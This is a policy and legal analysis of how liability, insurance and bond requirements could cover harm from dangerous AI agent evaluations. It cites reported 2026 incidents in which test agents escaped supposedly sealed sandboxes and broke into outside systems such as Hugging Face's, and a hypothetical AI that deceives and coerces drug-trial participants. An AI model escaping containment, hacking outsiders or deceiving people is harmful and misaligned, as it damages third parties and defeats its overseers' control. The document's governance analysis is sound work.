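Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, accepts that no court could collect damages for a true catastrophe. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he therefore proposes punitive damages for near misses, which are smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophic. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives and coerces people into taking part, and 100 of them each suffer $100,000 of harm. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That risk has an expected cost of $2 billion, so each of the 100 receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

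This would turn a loss that nobody could pay into one that a large developer could. It could also make a bond more practical, because a surety that could never guarantee $1 trillion might be able to guarantee $2 billion. Weil does not propose such a bond.

Weil concedes that his method works poorly when near misses are unlikely. In the $500 billion case, the risk of catastrophe has an expected cost of $5 billion. A $5 billion award would make the developer bear that full cost only if every such test produced a near miss that was discovered. If only one test in ten did, the award would have to be $50 billion, which is everything the developer has. Near misses have not been especially rare in evaluations, but testers can fail to notice them for months.

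There are legal obstacles too. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to set them at a high multiple of the actual harm, such as the 200 in Weil's example. Weil thinks state courts could change these rules themselves, though legislation would give developers clearer warning.

The other part of his programme is compulsory insurance. The 2024 article suggests requiring more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, presents insurers as an alternative to the private safety auditors that developers would choose and pay under several current bills. An auditor that depends on a developer for repeat business has a reason to be lenient, whereas an insurer that misjudges the developer has to pay claims.

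The policy would cover all of a developer's operations and run for a year at a time. A major change, such as a new frontier training run, would make the insurer reassess the risk. A dangerous evaluation would be one of many activities under the policy, with no money reserved for it.

Weil limits the claim to what he calls the insurable layer, the harms that private capital can pay for. Beyond that layer, the insurer is judgment-proof too. An insurer with $20 billion of capital would treat a $500 billion catastrophe as a $20 billion one when setting its premium. Weil would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, hold them accountable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the extreme risks.

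He also argues that the precautions that prevent ordinary losses mostly reduce catastrophic risk too. His example is the Hugging Face breach, which involved weakened safeguards and failed containment, as the gravest scenarios would. This is plausible for evaluations, since better containment would help against both a small break-in and an escaped worm, but the overlap isn't complete. A tester could also reduce the claims against it by quickly warning victims to replace stolen passwords, which would do little to stop a worm. In 2024 Weil acknowledged that the cheapest ways to prevent ordinary harm might not reduce catastrophic risk to the same degree.

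### Whether the large developers are judgment-proof

How much of this applies to the leading developers depends on how much they could pay. In 2025, Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, considered whether they could pay a $20 billion liability, which he estimates is about the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. He thought it extremely unlikely that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon would be unable to pay, but that several start-ups probably would be. He thought OpenAI and Anthropic might survive by raising new money, but only if the disaster did not scare investors away.

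Both companies have grown much larger since then. Trout's figure for Anthropic was about $60 billion. In November 2026, Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares and ended its first day of trading worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). A $20 billion judgment would probably no longer bankrupt it.

Victims can't collect a company's market value, though. That value is what investors would pay for a share of future profits, and it would fall after a catastrophe, just when the company needed to sell new shares. Even if Anthropic received all $81 billion and has spent none of it, that cash is less than 5% of its market value. OpenAI is still using up cash. Its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted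 losses widen* (2026). Much of what such companies own is also hard to sell in a bankruptcy. Trout notes that start-ups' assets are mostly intangible and that their skilled staff can leave.

The amount victims can collect also depends on who is legally responsible. If the law held only a small contractor liable for a faulty test environment, victims could not collect from the developer's billions. Shavell suggests extending liability to a party that has a relationship with the injurer. This works best when that party can observe how careful the injurer is, as a developer could with a contractor it hires.

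For a true catastrophe, even the largest private policy would make little difference. Adding $20 billion of accurately priced cover to the $50 billion in the invented case would raise what the precaution saves the developer from $250 million to $350 million, but the precaution would still cost $1 billion. By Trout's figures, American property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion, so a single $500 billion bond would tie up nearly half of it.

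Trout concludes that AI companies' inability to pay for accidents is a smaller problem than the race for market share, founders' overconfidence, and the benefit competitors get from safety research they didn't pay for. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. As a sign of neglect, he cites reports that leading firms have rushed dangerous capability evaluations or finished them only after releasing the model.

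The 2026 incidents fit this view, since AISI and Anthropic both lacked monitoring that was probably cheap. In the invented case, monitoring that cost $10 million and halved the 1% risk would be worth buying for any developer with more than $2 billion to lose. Developers worth far more than that still went without monitoring, so a shortage of assets probably wasn't the reason. An outsider who insisted on monitoring might have helped more than a large sum in escrow.

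### Whether insurers would make tests safer

According to Trout, insurance reduces harm when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness that cover encourages. The insurer can make the developer bear part of each loss, charge less for better precautions, monitor the developer's conduct, or refuse cover altogether. Trout proposes compulsory cover, written by a specialised insurer and limited to catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders.

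In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) doubt that insurers can do this for many of the most significant AI risks. They point to cyber insurance, which in their view has largely failed to reduce policyholders' exposure. Companies did not have to report most attacks, so insurers had little data. Attackers also kept changing their methods. An unexpected surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 led insurers to double or triple many customers' premiums.

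Insurers also struggled to tell which customers were well protected. They relied on long questionnaires that often missed how a company had set up its safeguards, and an insurer that asked for more risked losing the customer to a competitor. Most premiums came to depend on a company's revenue or industry, so better security saved the customer little, as with the flat fee in the invented case.

The insurers did not always know which safeguards worked, either. After an attack, the lawyers they supplied sometimes preferred to keep that information out of the record in case someone sued. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to do similar things, such as requiring symbolic safeguards that help in court without making the system safer. They would rather governments first require companies to report risks and incidents.

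Weil replies to such doubts that insurers have covered new risks before. They insured satellite launches before there was any loss history, and reactors before any had melted down. They need only a price at which they are willing to offer coverage, and they can charge more when there is little evidence. This is a good answer to the lack of data, but it does not address the problem of inspection. A high price that doesn't depend on precautions would discourage tests without making the remaining ones safer.

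An evaluation should be easier to inspect than a company's whole computer network, because it has a start and an end, few organisations run one, and the tester can record everything the agent does. Anthropic used such records to identify its three cases within about a day, and a surety could ask to see a tester's records before bonding the next test.

But the surety would often have only a few days to decide. A questionnaire would not have revealed the open connection behind Anthropic's incidents, because Anthropic and Irregular would have answered in good faith that the environments were sealed. The surety would have had to test the environments itself to find the connection.

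## Who has the legal power to require a bond

Congress or a state legislature could probably require a bond before a dangerous agent evaluation, but no known law does so. Agencies, courts and private companies could demand one in narrower circumstances. Any such bond secures only what the tester legally owes to outsiders, so its value depends on when the law makes a tester pay for damage an escaped agent causes.

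### Statutes

A statute has the widest reach. It could specify which company counts as the tester, make a public agency the beneficiary on behalf of any victims, and forbid the test until the bond is in place. It could also create the liability that the bond secures.

Current American laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, require developers to provide information rather than money. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that California's SB 53, passed in 2025, relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have followed with similar laws. Neither SB 53 nor New York's version, the RAISE Act, is known to require a bond or insurance.

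The main federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026), would require developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo audits and report serious incidents within 72 hours. None of the bill's nine sections requires a bond or insurance. Congress could add such a requirement fairly easily, because the bill already bars large developers from developing or operating a frontier model until they file a disclosure statement and pay a fee. Congress could make proof of financial security part of that filing. As drafted, the fee covers only the cost of running the register.

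An amendment requiring a bond would need careful wording. The bill's definition of "deploy" excludes giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation, so a bond due on deployment wouldn't cover the tests it was meant for. Requiring the bond at registration instead would leave out non-profits and contractors that test models but don't train them.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress has no known bond requirement. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state bills have failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice have become law. A bond bill would be among the demanding ones,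 because no developer is known to post a bond for its evaluations.

Article 2(8) of the EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model or system goes on the market, unless the testing happens in real-world conditions. The Act defines real-world testing as testing a system for its intended purpose. A live evaluation that asks an agent to break into computers probably doesn't meet that definition, so it would likely stay exempt.

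Two other articles deal with tests that regulators supervise. Article 57 sets up "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies develop AI under a regulator's guidance. (These are unrelated to the technical sandboxes that contain agents.) Article 60 covers real-world tests of certain high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. In both cases, the company remains liable for damage under ordinary law but does not have to show that it can pay.

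EU law is stricter about experiments on people. The Clinical Trials Regulation requires every member state to have a system for compensating injured participants, through insurance, a guarantee or an equivalent arrangement suited to the risk. Sponsors submit proof of cover with their application for each trial. This is a useful precedent for requiring security for a single experiment, although trial participants, unlike the victims of an escaped agent, have agreed to take part.

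### Agencies using existing powers

An agency needs authority from Congress to require a bond. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that American agencies would need new legislation to license AI models. One reason is the major questions doctrine, under which courts won't read a power of great economic and political significance into a statute that does not clearly grant it. An agency that required a modest bond for ordinary losses would be claiming less power than one that required a licence, but a bond of billions of dollars, without which no test could go ahead, would look much like a licence.

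Even a direct instruction from Congress can fail to produce any bonds. The 1980 Superfund law, which covers the clean-up of contaminated land, required the executive branch to make classes of facilities show they could pay for the risks they created. The mining industry still had no such rule decades later. After environmental groups went to court, EPA proposed one for hard-rock mines in 2017, but decided in 2018 not to issue it.

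A federal appeals court upheld that decision in Idaho Conservation League v. Wheeler (2019). The court accepted EPA's interpretation of "risk" as the risk that taxpayers would have to fund a clean-up, not the risk to health and the environment. It also accepted EPA's finding that modern mining practices and other government programmes had made the financial risk too small to justify a new rule. The statute itself left the level of security largely to the executive's discretion.

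The court deferred to EPA's interpretation under a doctrine that the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024, so an agency would now have less freedom to choose a narrow meaning. But if a law told an agency to require bonds for evaluations "where the risk justifies it", the agency could still find that the risk was low, citing the modest losses so far and the tighter controls since July, and require nothing. To prevent this, a legislature could write a minimum bond amount and a deadline into the statute.

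The FRONTIER Act would restrict agencies further. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), no federal actor could restrict a frontier model because of such a risk in any other way.

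The bill's text also covers "conditioning" a model's development, which includes requiring a bond. An agency could not require a bond on the ground that a test threatened an imminent catastrophe, but it might still require one to cover ordinary break-ins if another statute allowed it. A bond covering worst-case damage would therefore be harder to defend than a small one.

The Secretary could try to include a bond in an emergency order, since an order can depend on whether specified safeguards are present. But a bond does not keep an agent contained, and a final order lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding.

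### Court orders and settlements

Courts mostly act after damage has occurred. In Grupo Mexicano v. Alliance Bond Fund (1999), the Supreme Court held that federal judges have no general power to freeze a company's assets while someone sues it for ordinary damages. State laws on attaching property allow some exceptions, but a victim can't normally make a developer set money aside just because it might be unable to pay later.

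Someone who went to court to stop a test in advance might have to post a bond themselves. Under the federal rules of procedure, a private party that asks for a preliminary injunction normally has to provide security to compensate the other side if the injunction turns out to be wrong. If the injunction would delay a model release, the security could be very large.

Settlements are more flexible because the defendant agrees to the terms. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, has settled fraud cases against telemarketers on terms that required them to post a performance bond before going back into business. The state attorneys general looking into the Hugging Face breach could seek a similar term for OpenAI's future evaluations, though it would bind only OpenAI.

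A private settlement is less likely. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, has no plans to sue, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*.

### Contracts

A company can also make a bond a condition of doing business. A cloud host could refuse to run live evaluations for customers who had not posted a bond, and an insurer could refuse to cover a developer whose testing contractors had none. Developers could also demand bonds from their contractors. A standard bond requirement in Irregular's contracts would cover its tests for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

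Requiring a bond by contract needs no legislation and could begin with the next contract. But a cloud host can't impose this requirement on a developer that runs tests in its own data centre, and the parties to a contract can agree to drop a term that becomes inconvenient. An outsider can generally enforce a promise only if the parties intended to benefit that outsider, so the contract would have to name anyone harmed by the test as a beneficiary.

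### Negligence after an escape

Under current American law, most claims over an escaped agent would have to rest on negligence. Courts readily award damages for careless injury to people and property, but often refuse them for purely financial loss. This makes it hard to recover the losses seen so far, which are mainly from investigation, repair and exposed data. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes that courts extend the duty of care to financial loss when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. An agent that breaks into a company's servers would be a clear example. Unless courts accept this, a bond might cover a machine that an agent wrecked but not the weeks of staff time a victim spent replacing credentials.

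Victims also have to show that the tester was careless, and the tester holds most of the evidence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that secrecy about testing procedures makes liability difficult to establish. Ramakrishnan would address this with a "malfunction" rule borrowed from product liability. Under this rule, if a model did something that closely resembled a crime or an intentional tort, the victim could take the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness.

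Existing law may already let courts find a developer at fault in some cases when an agent causes damage. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts can sometimes infer fault from the circumstances, as when a self-driving car runs a red light. A court could reason similarly about an agent that escaped a supposedly sealed environment. In a live evaluation, the tester opened the connection on purpose, so the argument would be about how well the tester supervised the agent.

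Other laws fill few of the gaps. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets some hacking victims sue, but it generally requires intentional access, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. *We should push for no fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes attributing the agent's intent to the company, so the law would treat OpenAI as if it had hacked Hugging Face. The EU's new product-liability directive, which takes effect in December 2026, helps individuals harmed by defective products on the market, so it would not help a company whose servers an unreleased model had damaged.

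### The case for strict liability

In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026), Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, argues that courts should treat advanced AI like blasting with dynamite. He reasons that because the system is so complex, its safeguards will always be imperfect, and a serious risk will remain however careful the tester is. Under this approach, judges and juries would no longer have to study current research to decide what counts as reasonable care. The company hosting a model and the one using it could each owe the victim the full amount. The same principle could spare victims from proving whether a developer or its contractor left a connection open.

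Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to activities that threaten physical harm, so it may not provide a remedy for stolen data. He suggests that state legislatures could act instead.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that courts will impose strict liability under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. In an influential version of the legal test, an activity's value to the community weighs against strict liability, and evaluations are valuable because they reveal dangers before a model goes on sale. Another factor, whether the activity is in common use, supports Porcaro's position because few organisations run dangerous agent evaluations.

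English law has its own strict liability for escapes. In Rylands v Fletcher, a case from the 1860s, water from a mill owner's reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine, and the courts made the mill owner pay without finding him careless. UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) considers whether the case could apply to OpenAI's escaped agents. Since Rylands, however, courts have treated the rule as a branch of nuisance law and confined it to isolated escapes from land. It therefore fits a break-in at a data company poorly, and it would probably not have helped anyone harmed by AISI's July exercise.

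A legislature could change the liability rules for the worst cases only. The model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable once an AI model causes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Existing law would still govern smaller losses, including those from every known evaluation incident.

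A bond under this bill would therefore secure liability for negligence below the damage threshold and strict liability above it. If an agent escapes despite proper care and causes $900 million in property damage, the developer owes nothing and the bond pays nothing. If the damage comes to $1.1 billion, the developer is liable and victims can claim on the bond. The bill also adds up harm over any 12-month period, so several smaller accidents could together cross the threshold, and a surety might not know for months which rule applied. The institute's summary mentions no duty to hold financial security. Without one, a developer could be strictly liable for a catastrophe and still be unable to pay the damages.

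Ramakrishnan prefers to develop negligence law, partly because it takes better account of the benefits that a risky activity brings to others. He also warns that the prospect of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, since what they find may be used against them. *We should push for no fault liability* attributes this problem to the fault requirement, because evidence a company gathers about its own safety may help a future plaintiff prove negligence.

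Strict liability would only partly solve the problem. The break-ins that Anthropic found by searching its old runs would expose the company to claims with or without strict liability.

### Proposals to waive liability

Some opponents of broad AI liability still accept liability when a model escapes during testing. Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that developers who submit to certified private oversight should be protected from lawsuits over what customers do with their models. But Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, thinks few people would dispute that the company "could and likely should" be liable if a model got out of a test and began defrauding strangers. His distinction makes it relatively easy to require a bond for evaluations, because the harm would not result from a customer's use of the model.

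The Trump administration also opposes waivers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee on 15 September that the best guarantee of safety is to hold AI's creators liable for what they build, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (2026). He said AI companies were asking for an exemption and urged Congress to refuse. FedScoop quotes a narrower request from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, for a waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations". However, OpenAI had earlier supported an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm.

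Bessent later said OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face breach (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*). He did not call for a bond in either appearance. Refusing a waiver preserves a victim's claim but doesn't ensure there will be money to pay it.

Under the proposed FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would have to hire licensed private organisations to assess their safety. Nobody could sue such an organisation over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. If one of these organisations ran a dangerous evaluation and the agent caused $2 billion in property damage, a bond securing the organisation's liability would pay nothing. The developer would not be immune, so a useful bond would have to secure the developer's liability instead.

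### Due process and a bond nobody can afford

In Packard v. Banton (1924), the Supreme Court upheld a New York law that required operators of taxis and other vehicles for hire in the state's largest cities to file a bond or insurance policy for $2,500 per vehicle, to pay for deaths, injuries and property damage. An operator had objected that the law singled out his trade and deprived him of property without due process. The Court added that one operator's difficulty in bearing the cost did not make the requirement unconstitutional.

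The precedent fits live evaluations better than isolated ones. The Court relied partly on the fact that taxis used public streets for profit, a use the state could have forbidden altogether. A live evaluation is somewhat similar, because the tester sends an agent out among other people's systems. A tester running an isolated evaluation could argue that it is using its own computers on its own premises.

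That reply would probably fail today. Courts now uphold most economic regulation if it has a rational basis, and the 2026 break-ins provide one for both kinds of test. Mark and Scher consider due process a negligible obstacle to licensing AI models, but advise lawmakers to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. For a bond, the tester would need to know how the regulator set the amount and have a way to challenge it that is quick enough for a pre-release test.

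Requiring a bond that no surety would issue and no tester could fund would amount to a ban. That would not necessarily be unconstitutional, because a legislature may ban a dangerous activity if it has a rational reason. But if a statute permits evaluations and tells an agency to set reasonable security, and the agency demands $500 billion for every test, a court could find that the agency exceeded its powers or acted arbitrarily.

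### Takings and fines

AI developers might argue that a bond requirement improperly charges them for permission to test. In Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District (2013), a Florida agency refused a building permit unless the landowner scaled back the project or paid to improve public wetlands elsewhere. The Supreme Court held that such a demand for money must be connected to the harm the project would do and roughly proportional to it. Sheetz v. County of El Dorado (2024) concerned a $23,420 traffic fee for a single home. The Court held that permit conditions imposed by legislation are not exempt from this kind of review, but it did not decide how closely a fee on a whole class of properties must match the effect of each one.

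Both cases concerned permits to build on a particular piece of land, so courts may well decline to apply them to software tests. If courts did apply them, a worst-case bond would be easier to challenge than a smaller one. In the earlier example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of $500 million in damage gives an expected damage of only $500,000, so the tester could call a $500 million bond disproportionate. The government could answer that the bond matches what the tester would owe after an accident, and that the tester loses only the fee for the bond if nothing goes wrong.

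If a bond is posted in cash, the government may also be unable to keep the interest. In Webb's Fabulous Pharmacies v. Beckwith (1980), the Supreme Court held that a Florida county could not keep the interest on private money deposited with a court. Perrings's plan to spend the interest from environmental bonds on public research might face the same objection in the United States.

The Constitution also prohibits excessive fines. The ban applies to payments the government imposes at least partly as punishment, so it should not affect a bond that compensates victims for proven losses. It could apply if the tester forfeited the full amount to the state for breaking a rule. In United States v. Bajakajian (1998), the Supreme Court stopped the government from keeping $357,144 that a traveller had failed to declare when leaving the country, because forfeiting it all would have been grossly disproportionate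 to the offence. Forfeiture of a $10 billion bond because an agent reached the internet but harmed nobody would be open to challenge on the same ground.

### Free speech

Developers could also argue that evaluations are research and that the First Amendment protects research as speech. Mark and Scher think the amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, the numerical values set in training. Even if the amendment applies, they expect a licensing scheme for models with procedural safeguards to survive. Rules that keep research findings secret would face a much stricter test. The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

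A bond for running an agent should be easier to defend than a rule about publication, because it regulates what the agent does to computers and leaves the tester free to publish the results. But the law on software as speech is still unsettled. Mark and Scher discuss Bernstein v. US Department of State, in which a researcher challenged the licence he needed to share encryption code. A district court agreed that the software was speech, but the case never produced a binding rule.

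If a court did treat an evaluation as protected speech, it would probably strike down a bond requirement that the developer could not afford. In Collin v. Smith (1978), neo-Nazis wanted to march in Skokie, Illinois, which required demonstrators to carry $350,000 of insurance. They could not obtain it, and the federal courts refused to let the village enforce the requirement against them. A university laboratory that could not find a surety might make a similar argument.

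### Federal preemption

States can require a bond before Congress acts, but Congress can override them. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers to disclose information about catastrophic risks, undergo outside assessment, or report incidents. Financial security is not among those obligations, and general tort law would survive because it does not target AI developers.

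A state bond could still fall under the ban on requiring outside assessment. The bill defines outside assessment to include any "approval" that a developer must obtain before an evaluation, if the requirement relates to reducing catastrophic risk. A surety that inspected the sandbox before issuing a bond would be assessing the developer's precautions, and its refusal would stop the test. A bond for ordinary losses that any surety could issue based on the developer's finances would be more likely to avoid the ban, but it would give the developer little incentive to improve the sandbox.

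States would also keep more power over contractors than over developers. The bill defines a developer as an organisation that builds, trains or owns a model, so a contractor that only builds test environments would fall outside the preemption rule. A state could therefore require a bond from the contractor but not from the much richer company that hired it.

### Tests moved abroad

If a bond law covered only tests run on computers in the United States, a developer could avoid it by using an overseas data centre, even if its staff stayed in California. A law that applied to any company doing business in the country, wherever it tested, would be harder to avoid. American courts presume that federal statutes apply only within the United States, so Congress would have to state clearly that the bond requirement covered foreign tests. Congress could also require security before a developer sold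 a model in the United States, but the dangerous evaluation would usually be over by then.

Congress would find it harder to require bonds from foreign testers. It could make an American developer post a bond before lending a model to AISI, but it could not easily require one from AISI itself, because that would mean regulating a foreign government. It would have even less influence over a Chinese developer that tested its own model in China, although the agent could attack American companies just as easily from there.

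If a country can require a foreign tester to post a bond, perhaps as a condition of access to its market, victims there could claim against a domestic surety. Without the bond, they might win in their own courts but be unable to collect from a company whose assets are all abroad.

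## How the amount would be set

A law requiring a bond would have to state the amount or tell an agency how to calculate it. The amount could be a flat sum, the expected loss, the maximum probable loss or the worst-case loss. If a test usually harms nobody but could in rare cases do enormous damage, the largest of these amounts can be 100,000 times the smallest.

### Four rules applied to one evaluation

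In a hypothetical example, a live evaluation has a 90% chance of causing outsiders no loss, a 9.9% chance of causing $1 million in losses, a 0.099% chance of $1 billion and a 0.001% chance of $100 billion.

A flat sum would not reflect these odds. If the law required a $5 million bond for every dangerous evaluation, the bond would cover all of a $1 million loss but only 0.5% of a $1 billion loss.

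To find the expected loss, the regulator multiplies each loss by its probability and adds up the results. The $1 million outcome contributes $99,000, the $1 billion outcome $990,000 and the $100 billion outcome $1 million, for a total of about $2.1 million. Nearly half of the total comes from the $100 billion outcome, which has a 1-in-100,000 chance of occurring. The total would make a good fee, because if 100,000 such tests each paid $2.1 million into a common fund, the fund would on average cover the losses from all of them. But a bond secures a single test. There is a 99.9% chance that $2.1 million would be more than that test needs, and otherwise it would cover almost none of the loss.

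The maximum probable loss is the amount that the damage has only a stated small chance of exceeding, so the regulator has to choose that chance first. At a threshold of 1 in 1,000, the amount is $1 million, because the chance of a larger loss is exactly 1 in 1,000. At 1 in 10,000 it is $1 billion, and at 1 in 10 million it is $100 billion. Small changes in the estimated probabilities can also change the amount greatly. If new evidence raised the chance of a $1 billion loss from 0.099% to 0.11%, the amount at the 1-in-1,000 threshold would rise from $1 million to $1 billion.

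The worst-case loss is also $100 billion, but only because the invented list of outcomes stops there.

| Rule | Security required | Chance of a larger loss | Share of expected loss covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat sum | $5 million | 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| Expected loss | $2.1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| Maximum probable loss, 1 in 1,000 | $1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| Maximum probable loss, 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 53% |
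| Maximum probable loss, 1 in 10 million | $100 billion | None | 100% |
| Worst-case loss | $100 billion | None | 100% |

The regulator must also decide what counts as one evaluation. Suppose the tester splits the runs into ten batches and posts a separate bond for each. Each batch carries a tenth of the risk, so its chance of causing more than $1 million in losses is 1 in 10,000. At the 1-in-10,000 threshold, the tester would post a $1 million bond per batch instead of $1 billion for the whole evaluation, although the danger is the same. To prevent this, the law could apply the threshold to all tests of one model combined, or to a year of testing.

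### Driverless cars

California requires a flat sum for tests of driverless cars on public roads, regardless of how many cars a manufacturer tests. The manufacturer can meet the requirement with a $5 million bond from a licensed surety, according to *Surety Bond* in the California Code of Regulations. It can also use insurance or a certificate of self-insurance for the same amount.

The $5 million figure is set in California's Vehicle Code, so the Department of Motor Vehicles can't change it by regulation. The department has since changed its own rules to allow driverless trucks weighing more than 10,000 pounds, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. A heavy truck can do much more damage than a car, but the flat sum is the same for both.

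For AI evaluations, the main advantage of a flat sum is speed, because a tester with a few days' notice would already know the amount and could keep a bond ready. The disadvantage is that the sum could be wrong by far more than it could for cars. A single car can injure only the people near it, so $5 million is unlikely to be wrong by a factor of thousands, but in the invented evaluation it could be wrong by a factor of 20,000.

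### Space launches

For private space launches in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calculates the maximum probable loss for each licensed activity, and the launch company must buy that much insurance or show in another way that it can pay. The federal regulation *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities* (eCFR, as updated to August 2026) sets the probability threshold at 1 in 10 million for harm to third parties and 1 in 100,000 for government property.

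In a report to Congress, FAA (2021) explains how it arrives at the figure. Until 2015, it estimated how many people falling debris would kill or seriously injure, and near the launch site it multiplied that number by 1.5 to allow for fires and collapsing buildings. It then counted $3 million per casualty and added 50% for property damage. For example, if it estimated that debris would kill or seriously injure ten people near the launch site, it would have counted 15 casualties at $45 million, or $67.5 million with property damage.

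The current method simulates thousands of possible accidents, covering each way the rocket could fail and each moment it could happen. Every simulated accident has a probability and a number of casualties. The FAA adds up the probabilities to find the chance of at least one casualty, at least two, and so on, then takes the number of casualties at which that chance reaches the 1-in-10-million threshold. It makes a similar calculation for buildings.

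When the FAA wrote its report, none of the launches it regulates had injured a member of the public, so the agency had even less loss data than an AI regulator would have today. It could still estimate losses because the physics of falling debris is well understood and the agency knows roughly where people live. But an AI agent can choose its targets and change its method when something fails, so a list of simulated accidents could easily omit the one that happens.

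The launch rules also cap the third-party cover the FAA can require at $500 million, or at the most the world insurance market offers at a reasonable cost if that is less. The government may pay successful claims above the required amount, up to a further $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025).

Under these rules, the hypothetical evaluation would have a maximum probable loss of $100 billion, but the tester would have to secure only $500 million, about 29% of the expected loss. Changing the threshold would not affect this amount unless the regulator relaxed it to 1 in 1,000, because the cap would apply at any stricter threshold.

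The FAA's definition of loss would also need changing. It covers only bodily injury and damage to tangible property, which would exclude most of the losses the 2026 evaluations caused outsiders. The agency also counts only losses that victims could legally claim. A bond regulator that did the same would have to predict how far courts will compensate purely financial losses. If courts mostly refuse, a $1 billion cyber incident might produce far less than $1 billion in valid claims, and a smaller bond would cover them.

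### Offshore oil

Offshore oil rules start from the worst case. The operator estimates the largest spill its facility could cause, and a table converts the volume into an amount of security. On the outer continental shelf, the federal seabed beyond state waters, BOEM's *Coverage Requirements For Worst Case Oil Spill Discharge Volumes* gives these amounts:

| Worst-case spill | Security required |
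|---|---|
| Over 1,000 and up to 35,000 barrels | $35 million |
| Over 35,000 and up to 70,000 barrels | $70 million |
| Over 70,000 and up to 105,000 barrels | $105 million |
| Over 105,000 barrels | $150 million |

The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), which regulates offshore energy, can raise the amount required for an unusually risky facility by one or more levels. But it can never require more than $150 million, according to the regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *How much OSFR must I demonstrate?* An operator with several facilities posts only the highest amount that applies to any one of them.

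Under a companion rule that FindLaw also reproduces, the "worst case" for a well is four times the uncontrolled flow the operator expects in the first 24 hours. In effect, this assumes that someone stops the leak within about four days. The Deepwater Horizon well in the Gulf of Mexico flowed for nearly three months in 2010 and released about 4.9 million barrels, roughly 47 times the volume at which the table stops.

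BP (2016), whose well it was, put the total cost at $61.6 billion before tax. Soundings (2018) reported that the figure had since risen to around $65 billion. The $150 million maximum is less than 0.25% of either total. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because BP's total includes costs the security was never meant to cover, such as a $175 million settlement with investors. Still, BP paid mainly because it was rich enough to, and it sold assets to help raise the money. A small operator with the same well might have gone bankrupt.

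The law also limits an operator's liability for spill damage, though not for clean-up costs. BOEM (2023) raised that limit from about $137.7 million to $167.8 million to account for inflation, and any further increase beyond inflation would need an act of Congress. (BP waived the lower limit that applied in 2010.)

An AI regulator could adopt the table but not its maximum. It could place each evaluation in one of a few classes, according to what the agent can reach and what it might do there, and assign a bond amount to each class. This would be nearly as quick as setting a flat sum and would match the risk more closely. Someone would still have to decide which evaluations belong in the top class and how large a bond they require.

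### Estimating the damage an agent could do

An estimate for a single evaluation has two parts: the chance that the agent attacks outsiders and the damage if it does. The chance depends on the agent's capability, its internet access, the safeguards the tester has removed and the number of runs. The damage equals the number of systems the agent attacks directly, multiplied by a factor for spread between victims and by the average loss per system.

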